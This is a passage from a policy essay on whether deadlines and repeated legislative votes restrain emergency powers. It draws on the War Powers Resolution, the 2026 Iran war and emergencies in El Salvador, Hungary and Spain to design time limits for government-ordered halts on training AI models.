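Officials therefore act first, under whatever old laws they can find. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 the government wanted to take over the insurer AIG, but the 1932 statute it relied on authorized only loans, so officials structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. After September 2001, the Bush administration went after al Qaeda's money partly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress had passed to restrict the president.

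Next, the executive asks for new powers, and in Posner and Vermeule's account Congress grants most but not all of what it asks for. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for authority to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets, without court review. The House of Representatives rejected one version of the bill, and share prices fell sharply. About two weeks after the Treasury's request, Congress passed a modified bill that added oversight and let Congress block the second half of the money, subject to the president's veto.

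Legislators give way partly because they fear blame. Representative Paul Ryan, who voted for the 2008 plan, said his colleagues' first choice was to vote against the bill and have it pass anyway. A confirmation vote on a training halt would put legislators in a similar position. Anyone who voted to end the halt would share the blame if the model later caused a disaster, while continuing the halt would mainly hurt one company.

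Posner and Vermeule argue that courts do even less in the first years of an emergency. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of a president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It decided against the government in 2006 and 2008, when the public was less afraid and the president less popular, but it did not order anyone's release in either case.

### Information, secrecy and the problem of new threats

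Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, adds that judges and legislators lack the information to second-guess the executive. He argues that the security services will not share secrets with them for fear of leaks, and that a policy that looks sensible from public information may be useless or harmful given the secret information.

His main opponent is Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, who once watched two nurses prepare a blood transfusion for his badly injured daughter. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. The routine took time in an emergency, but it prevented a common and deadly mistake. Holmes concludes that governments, too, do better in a crisis if they follow rules they wrote beforehand.

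Posner replies that such routines suit emergencies that recur. Hospitals have handled thousands of transfusions, but in September 2001 the government did not know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned. He accepts that the case for deference would be weaker after a second al Qaeda attack, because officials would know more. By the same reasoning, a legislature might give an agency broad discretion over the first few training halts and write firmer rules after seeing several.

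This is a good argument against specifying in advance exactly what officials must do, but a much weaker one against a deadline, which only sets when they must come back and explain themselves.

The point about secrecy also applies less to AI. In a terrorism case the government holds nearly all the evidence, but a developer under a halt has its own test results and a strong incentive to show them to legislators. Its account will be one-sided, but legislators will not have to rely on the agency's alone.

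### Public opinion as the limit

Posner and Vermeule think public opinion limits what presidents can do. In an interview with Stern (2011) about their book *The Executive Unbound*, Vermeule said that modern presidents are "slaves to opinion polls". They want to win elections and protect their reputations, and they can lead the public only where it is willing to go. Posner adds that a government can hide much of what it does about terrorism but cannot hide an attack that kills civilians, so voters can judge the results.

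The best evidence for this view is the change in the Bush administration's behaviour. After 2001 it claimed a constitutional power to defy some statutes, but in 2008 it accepted that it needed Congress. Posner and Vermeule do not think differences in the law explain the change. They point instead to the president's loss of popularity and credibility, and to the divisive questions a bank rescue raised about who would pay.

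Voters would find a training halt harder to judge. If no disaster followed, they could not tell from the result whether the halt had prevented one or been unnecessary. Most people would not notice a halt on a single model, especially if the order was confidential. Public opinion would therefore do little to restrain the agency, and the developer would still have to rely on formal limits.

### Breaking the law openly

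Oren Gross, also a legal scholar, takes a different view. Legal systems usually respond to a crisis either by applying the ordinary rules unchanged or by building exceptions into them. Gross thinks neither is adequate in some grave emergencies. In those cases, he argues, an official should break the law, say so publicly, and let the people decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve. If the people refuse, the official may have to answer for it in court and make amends.

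Gross aims to protect the law. An open violation leaves the rule unchanged, and officials who cannot be sure of forgiveness will hesitate to act.

Gross's model amounts to a confirmation vote without any prior grant of power. The official acts unlawfully from the first day and only a "yes" vote can put that right, whereas under Canada's Emergencies Act the cabinet acts lawfully from the first day and a "no" vote takes its powers away. If nobody votes, the official remains exposed to liability. This default is stricter than that of any statute in the earlier sections, but it applies to the official's liability and does not set an end date for the measure.

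Posner and Vermeule class Gross with their opponents, whom they call Madisonians after James Madison and who expect Congress to deliberate and judge for itself even in a crisis. Abraham Lincoln's conduct early in the Civil War illustrates the disagreement. Many of his first measures were illegal or close to it, and Congress later approved them and gave him large new powers. Gross could point out that Lincoln had to seek approval, but the threat of refusal may not deter anyone, because a legislature frightened enough to grant new powers will usually forgive illegal measures already taken.

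If an agency ordered a training halt while admitting that it had no authority to do so, the developer would also have a practical reason to ignore the order, since a court would be unlikely to enforce it. The government could still cut the power to the data centre, but that is a much more drastic step than issuing an order.

### Emergencies that become ordinary law

Gross treats an emergency as a departure from normal law. Scheppele (2006), in *Small Emergencies*, argues that emergencies and normal law are hard to separate in the United States. The country has been in some state of emergency almost continuously since the First World War, over storms, accidents and economic trouble as well as foreign threats. The legal system has absorbed these emergencies into ordinary public law.

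On this account, an emergency tends to add law instead of suspending it. The years after 2001 fit that pattern. Posner and Vermeule list five major counterterrorism statutes between 2001 and 2008, covering military force, surveillance, detention and military trials. France also adopted new anti-terrorism laws during its two-year emergency, according to an article from Temple University.

If Scheppele is right, officials can usually turn to another law when the limits in one get in their way, as British ministers did during the pandemic.

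### Three predictions

If the sceptics are right, the record of emergency restrictions should show the following.

| Prediction | Whose argument leads to it | How it might look in a training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Officials reinterpret the deadline | Posner and Vermeule | The agency says a limit on chips is not a "halt", so the 30 days never began |
| Legislators renew without scrutiny | Posner and Vermeule | Renewals pass after short debates with no new test results |
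| Expired powers return under another statute | Scheppele | The halt lapses, and the same limits come back as licensing conditions |

Posner gives the 2011 Libyan conflict as an example of a reinterpreted deadline. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, told Barack Obama that keeping US forces in the conflict would violate the War Powers Resolution, but Obama relied on other officials who disagreed. Under Gross's model, a president in that position would at least have had to admit to breaking the law.

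An easy renewal is weaker evidence that formal limits do little, because the danger may have continued. Renewals would support the sceptics only if they passed just as easily when the evidence of the danger had changed. Posner and Vermeule would add that fear matters more than an expiry date. They would expect a frightened legislature to renew almost anything, and a measure to fall out of use once the public loses interest, whether or not the law sets a date.

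They therefore disagree with people who think emergency powers only ever grow. A review published by the Brennan Center notes that in an earlier book they argued against the "ratchet effect", the idea that each emergency permanently enlarges executive power. Vermeule did tell Stern that executive power has tended to expand in the long run, but he attributed this mainly to a faster-changing world and the incentives of legislators and judges.

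A time limit can work even if the power it ended returns under another statute. If a legislature debates and passes a new licensing law, the deadline has forced a proper decision. The sceptics' case is much stronger when officials use an existing statute without seeking anyone's approval.

### Making evasion visible and costly

Defenders of formal limits can concede much of this. A deadline may restrain officials who do not strictly obey it, just as most drivers who exceed a speed limit would go faster without one. On the day the deadline passes, journalists, opponents and the affected companies know what to ask. The officials must stop, seek a vote or explain in public why the rule does not apply, and they can lose support or a court case if their explanation is weak.

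Much of the support for this reply comes from Huq's (2012) *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of *The Executive Unbound*. Huq argues that law and politics work together as "interlocking complements", so it is a mistake to ask which of them restrains a president. For example, Congress used conditions on spending bills to stop Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Opposition to closing the prison was political, but it needed a legal power to take effect.

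Huq also describes a White House meeting on 25 September 2008, at which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the head of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the central bank had reached the limits of its legal authority. As the meeting broke up, Paulson went down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation, which he would not have needed if law did not matter. Little more than a week earlier, officials had stretched the 1932 statute to lend AIG $85 billion. They evidently thought they could not stretch it to $700 billion, which suggests that even a legal limit that officials interpret very loosely can still constrain them at some point.

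A Law & Liberty review of the same book, published long before the Iran war of 2026, points out that presidents had sought approval from Congress for each of the three major wars since the end of the Cold War, and that most of the public wanted them to. So voters may care whether a president follows the legal procedure as well as whether the policy works.

Sceptics reasonably answer that legal procedure can also make evasion easier. Posner says that the Office of Legal Counsel enables presidents more than it constrains them, because they can publish its favourable opinions and tell critics that their lawyers approved. An agency could do the same with a legal memo about its training halt. Visibility alone may not deter evasion much either, since the British ministers kept using the older law after a parliamentary committee criticized that choice.

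A good test of the two views is to compare measures that have similar public support but different deadlines. Suppose some training halts lapse after 30 days and others after 90, and the public is equally worried about both. If Posner and Vermeule are right, both kinds of halt should last about equally long. If the defenders of formal limits are right, the 30-day halts should end sooner, or the agency should narrow them as the date approaches. Counting how many deadlines officials obey would not show which side is right. A government may end a measure on time because the public has tired of it, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, or it may overrun and face serious consequences, as the defenders would expect.

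Fair comparisons between short and long deadlines are hard to make, because legislators tend to set short deadlines for measures they already distrust, which would probably end early anyway. A rule that changes for unrelated reasons is a better test. For example, the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* made it harder for Congress to end national emergencies.

Defenders of formal limits should also be able to show what officials lose by overrunning a deadline. The evidence would be lost votes, lost court cases or concessions that the same officials would have avoided if they had continued an equally unpopular measure with no deadline. The losses may also come before the deadline, when a government drops a measure to avoid a defeat, as Canada's may have done in 2022.

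## Does a deadline end the measure? The 60-day clock on US military action

Since 1973, a president who sends US forces into fighting without approval from Congress has had 60 days to get it or stop. The approval works like a confirmation vote, although a war is not an emergency restriction. The rule therefore provides more than fifty years of evidence on whether officials stop when their time runs out. Presidents of both parties have continued past the deadline, including in the 2026 war with Iran.

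### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto, after years of unauthorized escalation in Vietnam. Despite its name, it is a binding statute. These are its main rules, from the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws:

1. The report. Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, the president must report to Congress. Some other deployments also require a report but do not start the clock.

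2. Termination. The president must "terminate any use" of those forces within 60 days after the report arrives or falls due, whichever is earlier. The exceptions are that Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the action, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an attack. A president therefore gains nothing by withholding the report.

3. Withdrawal. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires it while they leave.

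4. Removal by Congress. The two houses can order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. Since the *Chadha* ruling, most lawyers have regarded this clause as unconstitutional, and a joint resolution, which the president can veto, is the alternative.

5. Fast votes. Committees and both houses must deal with an authorization bill on a fixed timetable, provided that a member introduces it at least 30 days before the deadline.

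6. Funding. Nobody may infer consent from a spending law unless it specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it is meant to do so (U.S. Code).

The act also gives the president no new power to use force. A conservative critic quoted in *'Not How It Works'* (Wilkins, 2026) made this point by denying that presidents get "a 'free' 60 days".

Congress did not define "hostilities" or appoint anyone to announce that the clock had started or run out.

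### Kosovo, Libya and the boat strikes

In March 1999, Bill Clinton joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from Congress. The bombing lasted 78 days. A House vote to authorize it tied at 213 to 213. In May, Congress voted emergency money for the operation, and the Justice Department later argued that this funding amounted to authorization.

The funding clause seems to rule out treating a vote to fund a war as authorization for it. But according to *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026), an analysis by a former State Department lawyer, the executive branch has argued that one Congress cannot bind later ones in this way, and that the clause creates at most a presumption. The argument has some force, since Congress knew what it was paying for. Still, a vote for funding is poor evidence of consent, because many legislators who would refuse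 to authorize a war will fund it to avoid seeming to abandon troops in the field.

Barack Obama's administration reported the 2011 NATO air campaign in Libya to Congress as "hostilities", but at the 60-day mark it argued that the operation no longer qualified. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), its reasons were that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the means were modest. The strikes continued even though the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that they were hostilities.

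The second of those reasons reappeared in 2025, when the Trump administration was bombing boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress in September. In November an official told the *Washington Post* that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews were too far away to hurt Americans. Just Security points out that the same kind of strike on the same kind of target had evidently counted as hostilities two months earlier. Under the administration's reading, a president could keep bombing people indefinitely if they were unable to shoot back.

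Other presidents have restarted the clock by treating continuing hostilities as a series of separate events, a practice that Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls "salami slicing". The Reagan administration did this during at least ten months of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, sometimes telling Congress that it considered the matter closed. The Obama administration sent almost weekly reports on its airstrikes against Islamic State in August and September 2014, before claiming authority under a 2001 law instead. The Biden administration reported each round of its strikes on Iran-backed militias separately.

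The practice is partly reasonable, because a president who defends one ship in January and another in October has not fought a nine-month war. But the act does not specify how long or how complete a break must be before the next clash counts as a new conflict.

### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the deadline was 1 May. On 7 April he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April it fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Marines then seized the ship.

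NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that lawmakers expected the president to ask for the 30 extra days. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee on 30 April that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire. That day the Senate rejected a resolution to end the war by 50 votes to 47. On 1 May, while the blockade continued, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

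The administration's position had some support, because earlier presidents had also treated a lull as the end of hostilities and large-scale bombing had stopped. But critics found three problems with the letter.

The first was the meaning of the law. In 1973 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it had chosen "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict" and covered a dangerous confrontation before anyone had fired. The executive branch has used a narrower definition since 1975, based on exchanges of fire, but even under that definition, a serious risk to US forces counts as imminent hostilities, which are enough to start the clock. A blockade works by threatening to shoot, and the Supreme Court treated one as an act of war during the Civil War. Katherine Yon Ebright, a war powers expert at the Brennan Center, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the act's "text or design"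 suggests anyone can pause or terminate the clock.

The letter was also factually inaccurate, since US forces had fired on the Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April. On 1 May Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". On 4 May the Navy began to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

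The third problem was consistency. If the blockade and the naval escorts were separate from the war, the president should have sent Congress a new report on them. If they were part of the war, the original 60-day clock was still running. Anderson notes that earlier administrations filed a report after each incident, while this one had not, at least publicly.

US aircraft resumed strikes on Iran on 10 and 11 June, according to The Standing's *U.S. resumes Iran strikes for a second straight day* (2026). On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to strengthen the ceasefire. After Iran struck commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States launched new strikes on 7 July. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that the president called those strikes "defensive" and "limited" in his notice of 10 July. He declared the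 ceasefire over the same day and reimposed the blockade on 13 July. The administration regarded the renewed fighting as a new conflict with a new 60-day period, according to Rep. Larson's office's *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026).

The deadline depends heavily on which theory is right:

| Effect of the April ceasefire | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 1 May |
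| It paused the clock with 24 days left, until 7 July | 31 July |
| It ended the first clock, and July's fighting started a second | Early September |

If the clock only "pauses", as Hegseth put it, it would have run out at the end of July, but the administration claimed the full 60 days. All three dates had passed when the Senate voted again on 24 September, and Congress had not authorized the war.

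Members of Congress forced many votes on ending it. Senator Adam Schiff's office counted 15 in the Senate alone by November, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). These are the main ones:

| Date | Chamber | For ending the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 | Failed |
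| May | House | Tie | Tie | Failed |
| Early June | House | 215 | 208 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Passed |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 | Passed |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Failed |

The Senate had also voted on 19 May to bring a binding joint resolution out of committee, as Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) records.

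The June vote was the first time both chambers had passed such a measure (CBS News, 2026). But it was a concurrent resolution, so the president did not treat it as binding. The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been binding if it had become law. Two Republicans changed sides after a meeting at which Trump complained about the first vote. Both senators said they wanted to give the negotiations room.

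In the November debate, Senator Tim Kaine said again that the war had been illegal since the 60 days ran out and that Trump had ignored the June resolution, as Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports. Another Democrat said the war had taken 23 American lives and cost at least $47 billion.

Opponents of the war then turned to the budget, because government funding was due to run out on 11 December. On 1 December three Democratic senators proposed an amendment to bar spending on operations against Iran, with exceptions for defence, intelligence and evacuations (EconoTimes, 2026). Some Democrats also offered Republicans a larger defence budget in return for ending funding for offensive operations, including the blockade, according to Political Wire's *Senators Get Serious On Iran War Curbs* (2026). In *The Democrats Prepare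 to Cave on Iran*, Nicastro (2026) thought Congress was unlikely to defund the war that month. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the president will still have his veto.

The votes reveal how much the administration gained by denying that the deadline applied. Under the act as written, supporters of the war needed a majority in each house to continue it. In practice its opponents had to find the votes to stop it, and a majority was not enough. The lapse rule had become a reverse vote with a two-thirds threshold. On 23 June only 48 senators voted against ending the war, too few to authorize it if the other 50 had held together. (Some of those 50 might have accepted a limited authorization, so the comparison is only rough.)

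### Signs that the deadline still mattered

Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the 60-day mark a "toothless milestone". That is correct in the sense that the deadline did not end the Iran war. The sceptics' first prediction, that officials would reinterpret a deadline, also came true in every case above.

Anderson thinks this understates the deadline's effect. Presidents look for a reading of the act under which they comply, and adjust their operations to fit it, even though they could declare the act unconstitutional, as Trump has suggested it is. Anderson calls this "conspicuous compliance". In May, Hegseth described the escort mission as temporary and "separate and distinct" from the war, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces would not shoot first. Both descriptions fit older arguments about what counts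 as hostilities.

These statements are weak evidence of restraint, because officials can choose their words without changing their plans. The timing of the operations also gives little support to Anderson's argument. The ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline. The escort mission began three days after the deadline, and Trump suspended it at the request of diplomats who feared for the peace talks. Bombing resumed about a week after the House voted in June to end the war, and again two weeks after the Senate agreed. A shortage of munitions, high fuel prices and the coming election gave the president other reasons for caution.

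There is better evidence that the deadline influenced legislators. Susan Collins of Maine became the second Republican senator to vote to end the war, citing the 60-day limit as her reason. Lisa Murkowski, another Republican, drafted an authorization with exit criteria, and a House Republican proposed one that would have ended combat operations before August. The deadline gave them a reason to break with their president without condemning the war itself. Support for ending the war rose from 47 senators in April to 50 in June, although the war's unpopularity probably explains part of the increase.

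Some of this interest was wasted because it came too late for the fast-track rule. Senate leaders refused to give Murkowski's proposal the promised quick vote because it had come less than 30 days before the deadline. Legislators tend to pay attention to a deadline when it is close, but by then the act's fast track was no longer available.

The deadline therefore seems to have changed a few votes and influenced what officials said, with little visible effect on the fighting. A firmer conclusion would require comparing this war with a similar one that had no deadline.

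### A clock for training halts

In a training halt, the agency could use these arguments to keep its order in force past the deadline, and the developer could use them to avoid complying.

| Earlier argument | The agency's version | The developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo: funding is consent | The legislature passed our budget, so it approved the halt | The government helped pay for our data centre, so it approved the run |
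| Libya: the word no longer fits | A tenth of the chips are running, so this is no longer a halt | We are only evaluating the model, not training it |
| Boat strikes: our side faces no danger | The developer is losing no money, so the time limit does not apply | The model is sealed off, so the halt does not cover it |
| Iran: the clock stopped and restarted | We withdrew the order on day 29 and issued a new one | We ended that run and began another from a saved copy |

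Better definitions would help with the second and third rows. The law could define a halt as any official act that prevents a developer from using its chips to train a specified model. It could define training as any computation that changes the model's internal numbers. That would stop a developer from calling training an evaluation, since an ordinary test doesn't change those numbers. But no definition covers every case, so the law also has to specify who applies it.

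The War Powers Resolution in effect lets the president decide when the 60-day clock starts. Congress once made that decision itself. In October 1983 it determined that US forces in Lebanon had been in hostilities since 29 August, which fixed the start of the clock, and authorized them to stay for 18 months (*United States Code, 1994 Edition*). Passing a law each time is too slow for a 30-day halt. A simpler rule would start the clock when the developer has to stop, and let the developer register that date with a court if the agency does not.

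A complete ban on pausing would be a mistake, because an agency that lost its remaining days by lifting a halt early would have a reason to keep the halt until the last day. The law could instead count the days within a year on which any restriction applied to the same model. An agency that lifted all restrictions ten days into a 30-day halt would keep the other twenty days in case the danger returned. If it left the chips sealed, as the Navy left the blockade in place, the count would continue. A new order would get a fresh 30 days only if the confirming body agreed that it rested on new evidence.

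Courts are likely to be much more useful in a training halt than they have been in war. Judges have dismissed every suit to enforce the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president had broken it. Some held that war powers are a political question, and members of Congress generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. Anderson thinks this could change. In 2012 the Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine for disputes over statutes, and soldiers sent to fight have a strong claim to be heard. But a soldier who sues risks his career, and the army can end his case by reassigning him.

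A halted developer would not face these problems, because the order would name it, it would be losing money every day, and it could afford lawyers. The judge would only have to decide when the halt began and whether anyone had confirmed it, without assessing the model's dangers. The statute should require a ruling within days, because a court that took three months to rule on a 30-day limit would in effect extend the halt.

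The most important difference is that the 60-day deadline doesn't automatically end the military action. The president must stop an unauthorized war on day 60, but he still controls the ships, troops and money. Reformers therefore want to add an automatic funding cutoff, shorten the deadline and define "hostilities". Congress set a similar cutoff for Somalia, allowing the Pentagon to spend money on operations only through 31 March 1994, with narrow exceptions. US combat troops left by that date. Clinton had already promised to withdraw them by then, so the cutoff may have changed little, but it would have been harder to explain away than the 60-day limit, which a president can avoid by disputing what counts as "hostilities".

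An agency's power over a developer consists largely of legal orders and penalties. If the statute ends both at the deadline, the developer can restart its chips without anyone's permission, and the agency must go to court to stop it. This works only if every order with the same effect ends too, including orders to the company that rents out the chips or supplies the electricity. The agency must also be unable to punish the developer later for running the chips after the deadline. Otherwise a cautious developer would keep its chips off even with no order in force.

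## Do repeated votes restrain emergency powers or become routine?

Even where officials respect a deadline, the legislature can keep renewing the measure. The sceptics expect legislators to do so with little scrutiny, and any measure that lapses to return under another law. Both have happened in recent emergencies, but some renewal votes have made governments shorten, narrow or abandon their measures. The biggest difference between these outcomes is whether the government could win the vote on its own.

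### Governments that already held the votes

El Salvador's legislature declared a "state of exception" on 27 March 2022, after a surge of killings left more than 80 dead. Each decree suspends some constitutional rights for 30 days. Three quarters of all deputies must agree before the police can hold people longer than the usual 72 hours without bringing them to a judge. Deputies have renewed the emergency every month since. The 57th renewal runs until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

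La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports that 57 of El Salvador's 60 deputies voted in September to renew the state of exception, without debate. The opposition holds the other three seats. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reports 57 votes for renewal again in October. Ackerman's top threshold of 80 percent would require only 48 votes, so it would not block a renewal today.

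Ackerman's rising majorities might have made a difference in El Salvador in 2022. The legislature then had 84 seats, and 67 deputies voted for the first renewal of the emergency, one short of 80 percent. If support had stayed at that level, Ackerman's schedule would have ended the emergency after about six months, although the government could probably have found one more vote. The legislature later cut itself to 60 seats, and President Nayib Bukele's party won nearly all of them in 2024. La Prensa credits the emergency with helping Bukele win a second term, despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. This is the danger Ackerman saw in holding elections during an emergency, and it suggests that a high threshold has to take effect before the next election.

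Supporters of El Salvador's emergency point to the fall in homicides. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) counts 224 days without a homicide in 2026 by late September, or about five days in six. In 2015 the country had 106 homicides per 100,000 people. The September decree justified renewal by citing drug trafficking and attempted gang recruitment of young people. On this reasoning, supporters could cite more violence as proof that the emergency is needed and less violence as proof that it works, so it is hard to say what evidence would justify ending it.

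The detentions and deaths have not changed the votes either. La Prensa puts the number of detainees at 93,162 or more and reports that human rights groups have recorded 570 deaths in custody. But Bukele remains very popular. Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that deputies are doing what voters want, and that no voting rule would change this.

Hungary's governing parties had a smaller majority but kept emergency powers for even longer. During a "state of danger", the government can override acts of parliament by decree. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) traces how one emergency led to the next. The government declared a state of danger over COVID-19 in March 2020, lifted it in June and declared another in November. It kept the second one after lifting most health restrictions, and when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it used it to issue decrees about the war. In May, parliament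 amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day, a week before it ended the emergency over COVID-19.

Since November 2022, Hungary's government has been able to declare a state of danger for only 30 days. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights group, two thirds of the members of parliament present must then authorise any extension, which can last up to 180 days, and the law doesn't limit the number of extensions. The dates imply seven extensions by May 2026. UNN's *Hungary extends state of emergency for 180 days amid war in Ukraine* reports that members approved one in 2024 by 135 votes to 47. The last passed by 127 to 56 in October 2025, as Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports. Two thirds of those 183 votes is 122, so the government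 had five to spare.

The stated reasons for renewal became formulaic. Horváth compared three successive authorising acts and found their texts almost identical. Each memorandum repeated that the war and its consequences for Hungary "have not changed in the recent period". None explained why ordinary law was inadequate or why every extension had to run for the full 180 days.

By the end of 2024 the Hungarian government had issued 1,081 emergency decrees, and Horváth found no connection to the pandemic or the war in more than a hundred of them. One decree in 2025 gave the justice minister access to secret files in a human trafficking case. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), the opposition had little chance to challenge decrees publicly in parliament, and nothing ensured a quick constitutional review.

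Ministers used the power less as each crisis eased. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary government decrees in the first months of the pandemic, but made up less than a fifth of the total in the last nine months of 2024. The renewal votes can't explain that decline, because parliament authorised the same powers each time.

Ackerman's 80 percent threshold would have defeated both renewals with known vote counts, since Hungary's government had 74 percent of the votes in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. But the government held two thirds of the seats, so it could have amended the constitution to remove the threshold, as it did in 2022 to loosen the emergency rules. An escalating supermajority gives little protection if a smaller majority can repeal it. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) reports a related point from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, that requiring parliament's authorisation does not limit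 a government with a stable two-thirds majority.

### How Hungary's emergency ended

Voters removed that majority in April 2026. OSW's *Sto dni rządu Magyara* (2026), a commentary from a Polish research institute, reports that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, also won enough seats to amend the constitution. He could therefore have renewed the emergency, but he let it expire on 13 May. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the expiry in its annual report.

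No government ever lost a renewal vote, but the expiry date made the emergency easier to end because Magyar did not have to repeal anything or win a vote.

The decrees were harder to get rid of. At its first session, four days before the deadline, the new parliament voted 190 to 6 to turn the emergency decrees into law. XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026) reports that it bypassed normal parliamentary procedure to do so. A human rights lawyer had told Telex that the outgoing majority would probably pass the decrees it cared about before the election, but in the end its opponents preserved them. They had a practical reason to do so. By the end of 2024 the decrees had already departed from 224 acts, on matters from electricity to bankruptcy, and a sudden return to the old rules could have disrupted many people's affairs.

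Magyar has also kept an older emergency. Hungary first declared a "crisis situation" over mass immigration in March 2016, according to D&T (2025). infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reports that the new government extended it in September 2026 to the end of the year, and that Magyar promised to use the remaining weeks to create a lawful and working system. The government decided this extension itself. The two-thirds rule doesn't explain the different outcome, though, because Magyar had the votes to continue both emergencies.

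### Fifteen days or six months

Spain is the best case for repeated votes. Under its constitution, the government can declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, and only the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, can extend it, by a simple majority. When COVID-19 arrived, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's coalition held only 155 of the 350 seats, so it needed help from other parties to extend it.

| Vote in 2020 | Length of extension | For | Against | Abstained |
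|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 15 days | 321 | 0 | 28 |
| 9 April | 15 days | 270 | 54 | 25 |
| 22 April | 15 days | 269 | 60 | 16 |
| 6 May | 15 days | 178 | 75 | 97 |
| 20 May | 15 days | 177 | 162 | 11 |
| 3 June | 15 days | 177 | 155 | 18 |
| 29 October | 6 months | 194 | 53 | 99 |

Support fell quickly after the first wave peaked, and the government had to bargain. In May it wanted an extension of about a month but settled for another 15 days to win the votes of a centre-right party. In June it gave regional governments control over the last stage of reopening. The emergency ended on 21 June, after fourteen weeks.

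When infections rose again in October, Sánchez declared a second state of alarm and asked Congress for a single six-month extension. The prime minister would report to Congress every two months, but Congress would not vote again. In October 2021, more than five months after the emergency had ended, the Constitutional Court ruled the extension unconstitutional. It objected that Congress had approved six months of restrictions without knowing which ones regional leaders would impose, and had given up its regular control over them.

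Spain had the same prime minister and Congress in both waves, so the comparison is unusually fair. The government made concessions every two weeks under the short interval, but could do all its bargaining over a single vote under the long one. However, the second wave differed from the first, and some parties may have been as tired of the fortnightly disputes as the government was.

South Africa's experience in the pandemic shows that short time limits achieve little without a vote. The government relied on the Disaster Management Act of 2002, which lets a minister declare a state of disaster for three months and then extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022, and the minister extended it more than 20 times without needing Parliament's approval.

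### What legislators knew

Even a divided legislature may renew a power if it doesn't know how officials are using it. In May 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 250 to 153 to extend three surveillance powers, two of them from the PATRIOT Act. One let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations. The public did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans, and some members of Congress had not read the classified explanation of the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the powers next expired, in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day, then renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection.

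The three powers expired again in March 2020. An official inquiry had recently found serious errors in the FBI's applications to monitor a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, which made many Republicans more suspicious of surveillance. The House had passed a renewal by 278 to 136, and in May the Senate passed a version with stronger safeguards by 80 to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a text. The powers lapsed even though large majorities in both houses had voted to renew them in some form, which supports the concern about holdouts. However, investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

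Legislators who withhold their votes can also win a shorter renewal, so that the next vote comes sooner. In 2024, House Republicans who distrusted the FBI got Section 702 renewed for two years instead of the five first proposed. Section 702 is a separate power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

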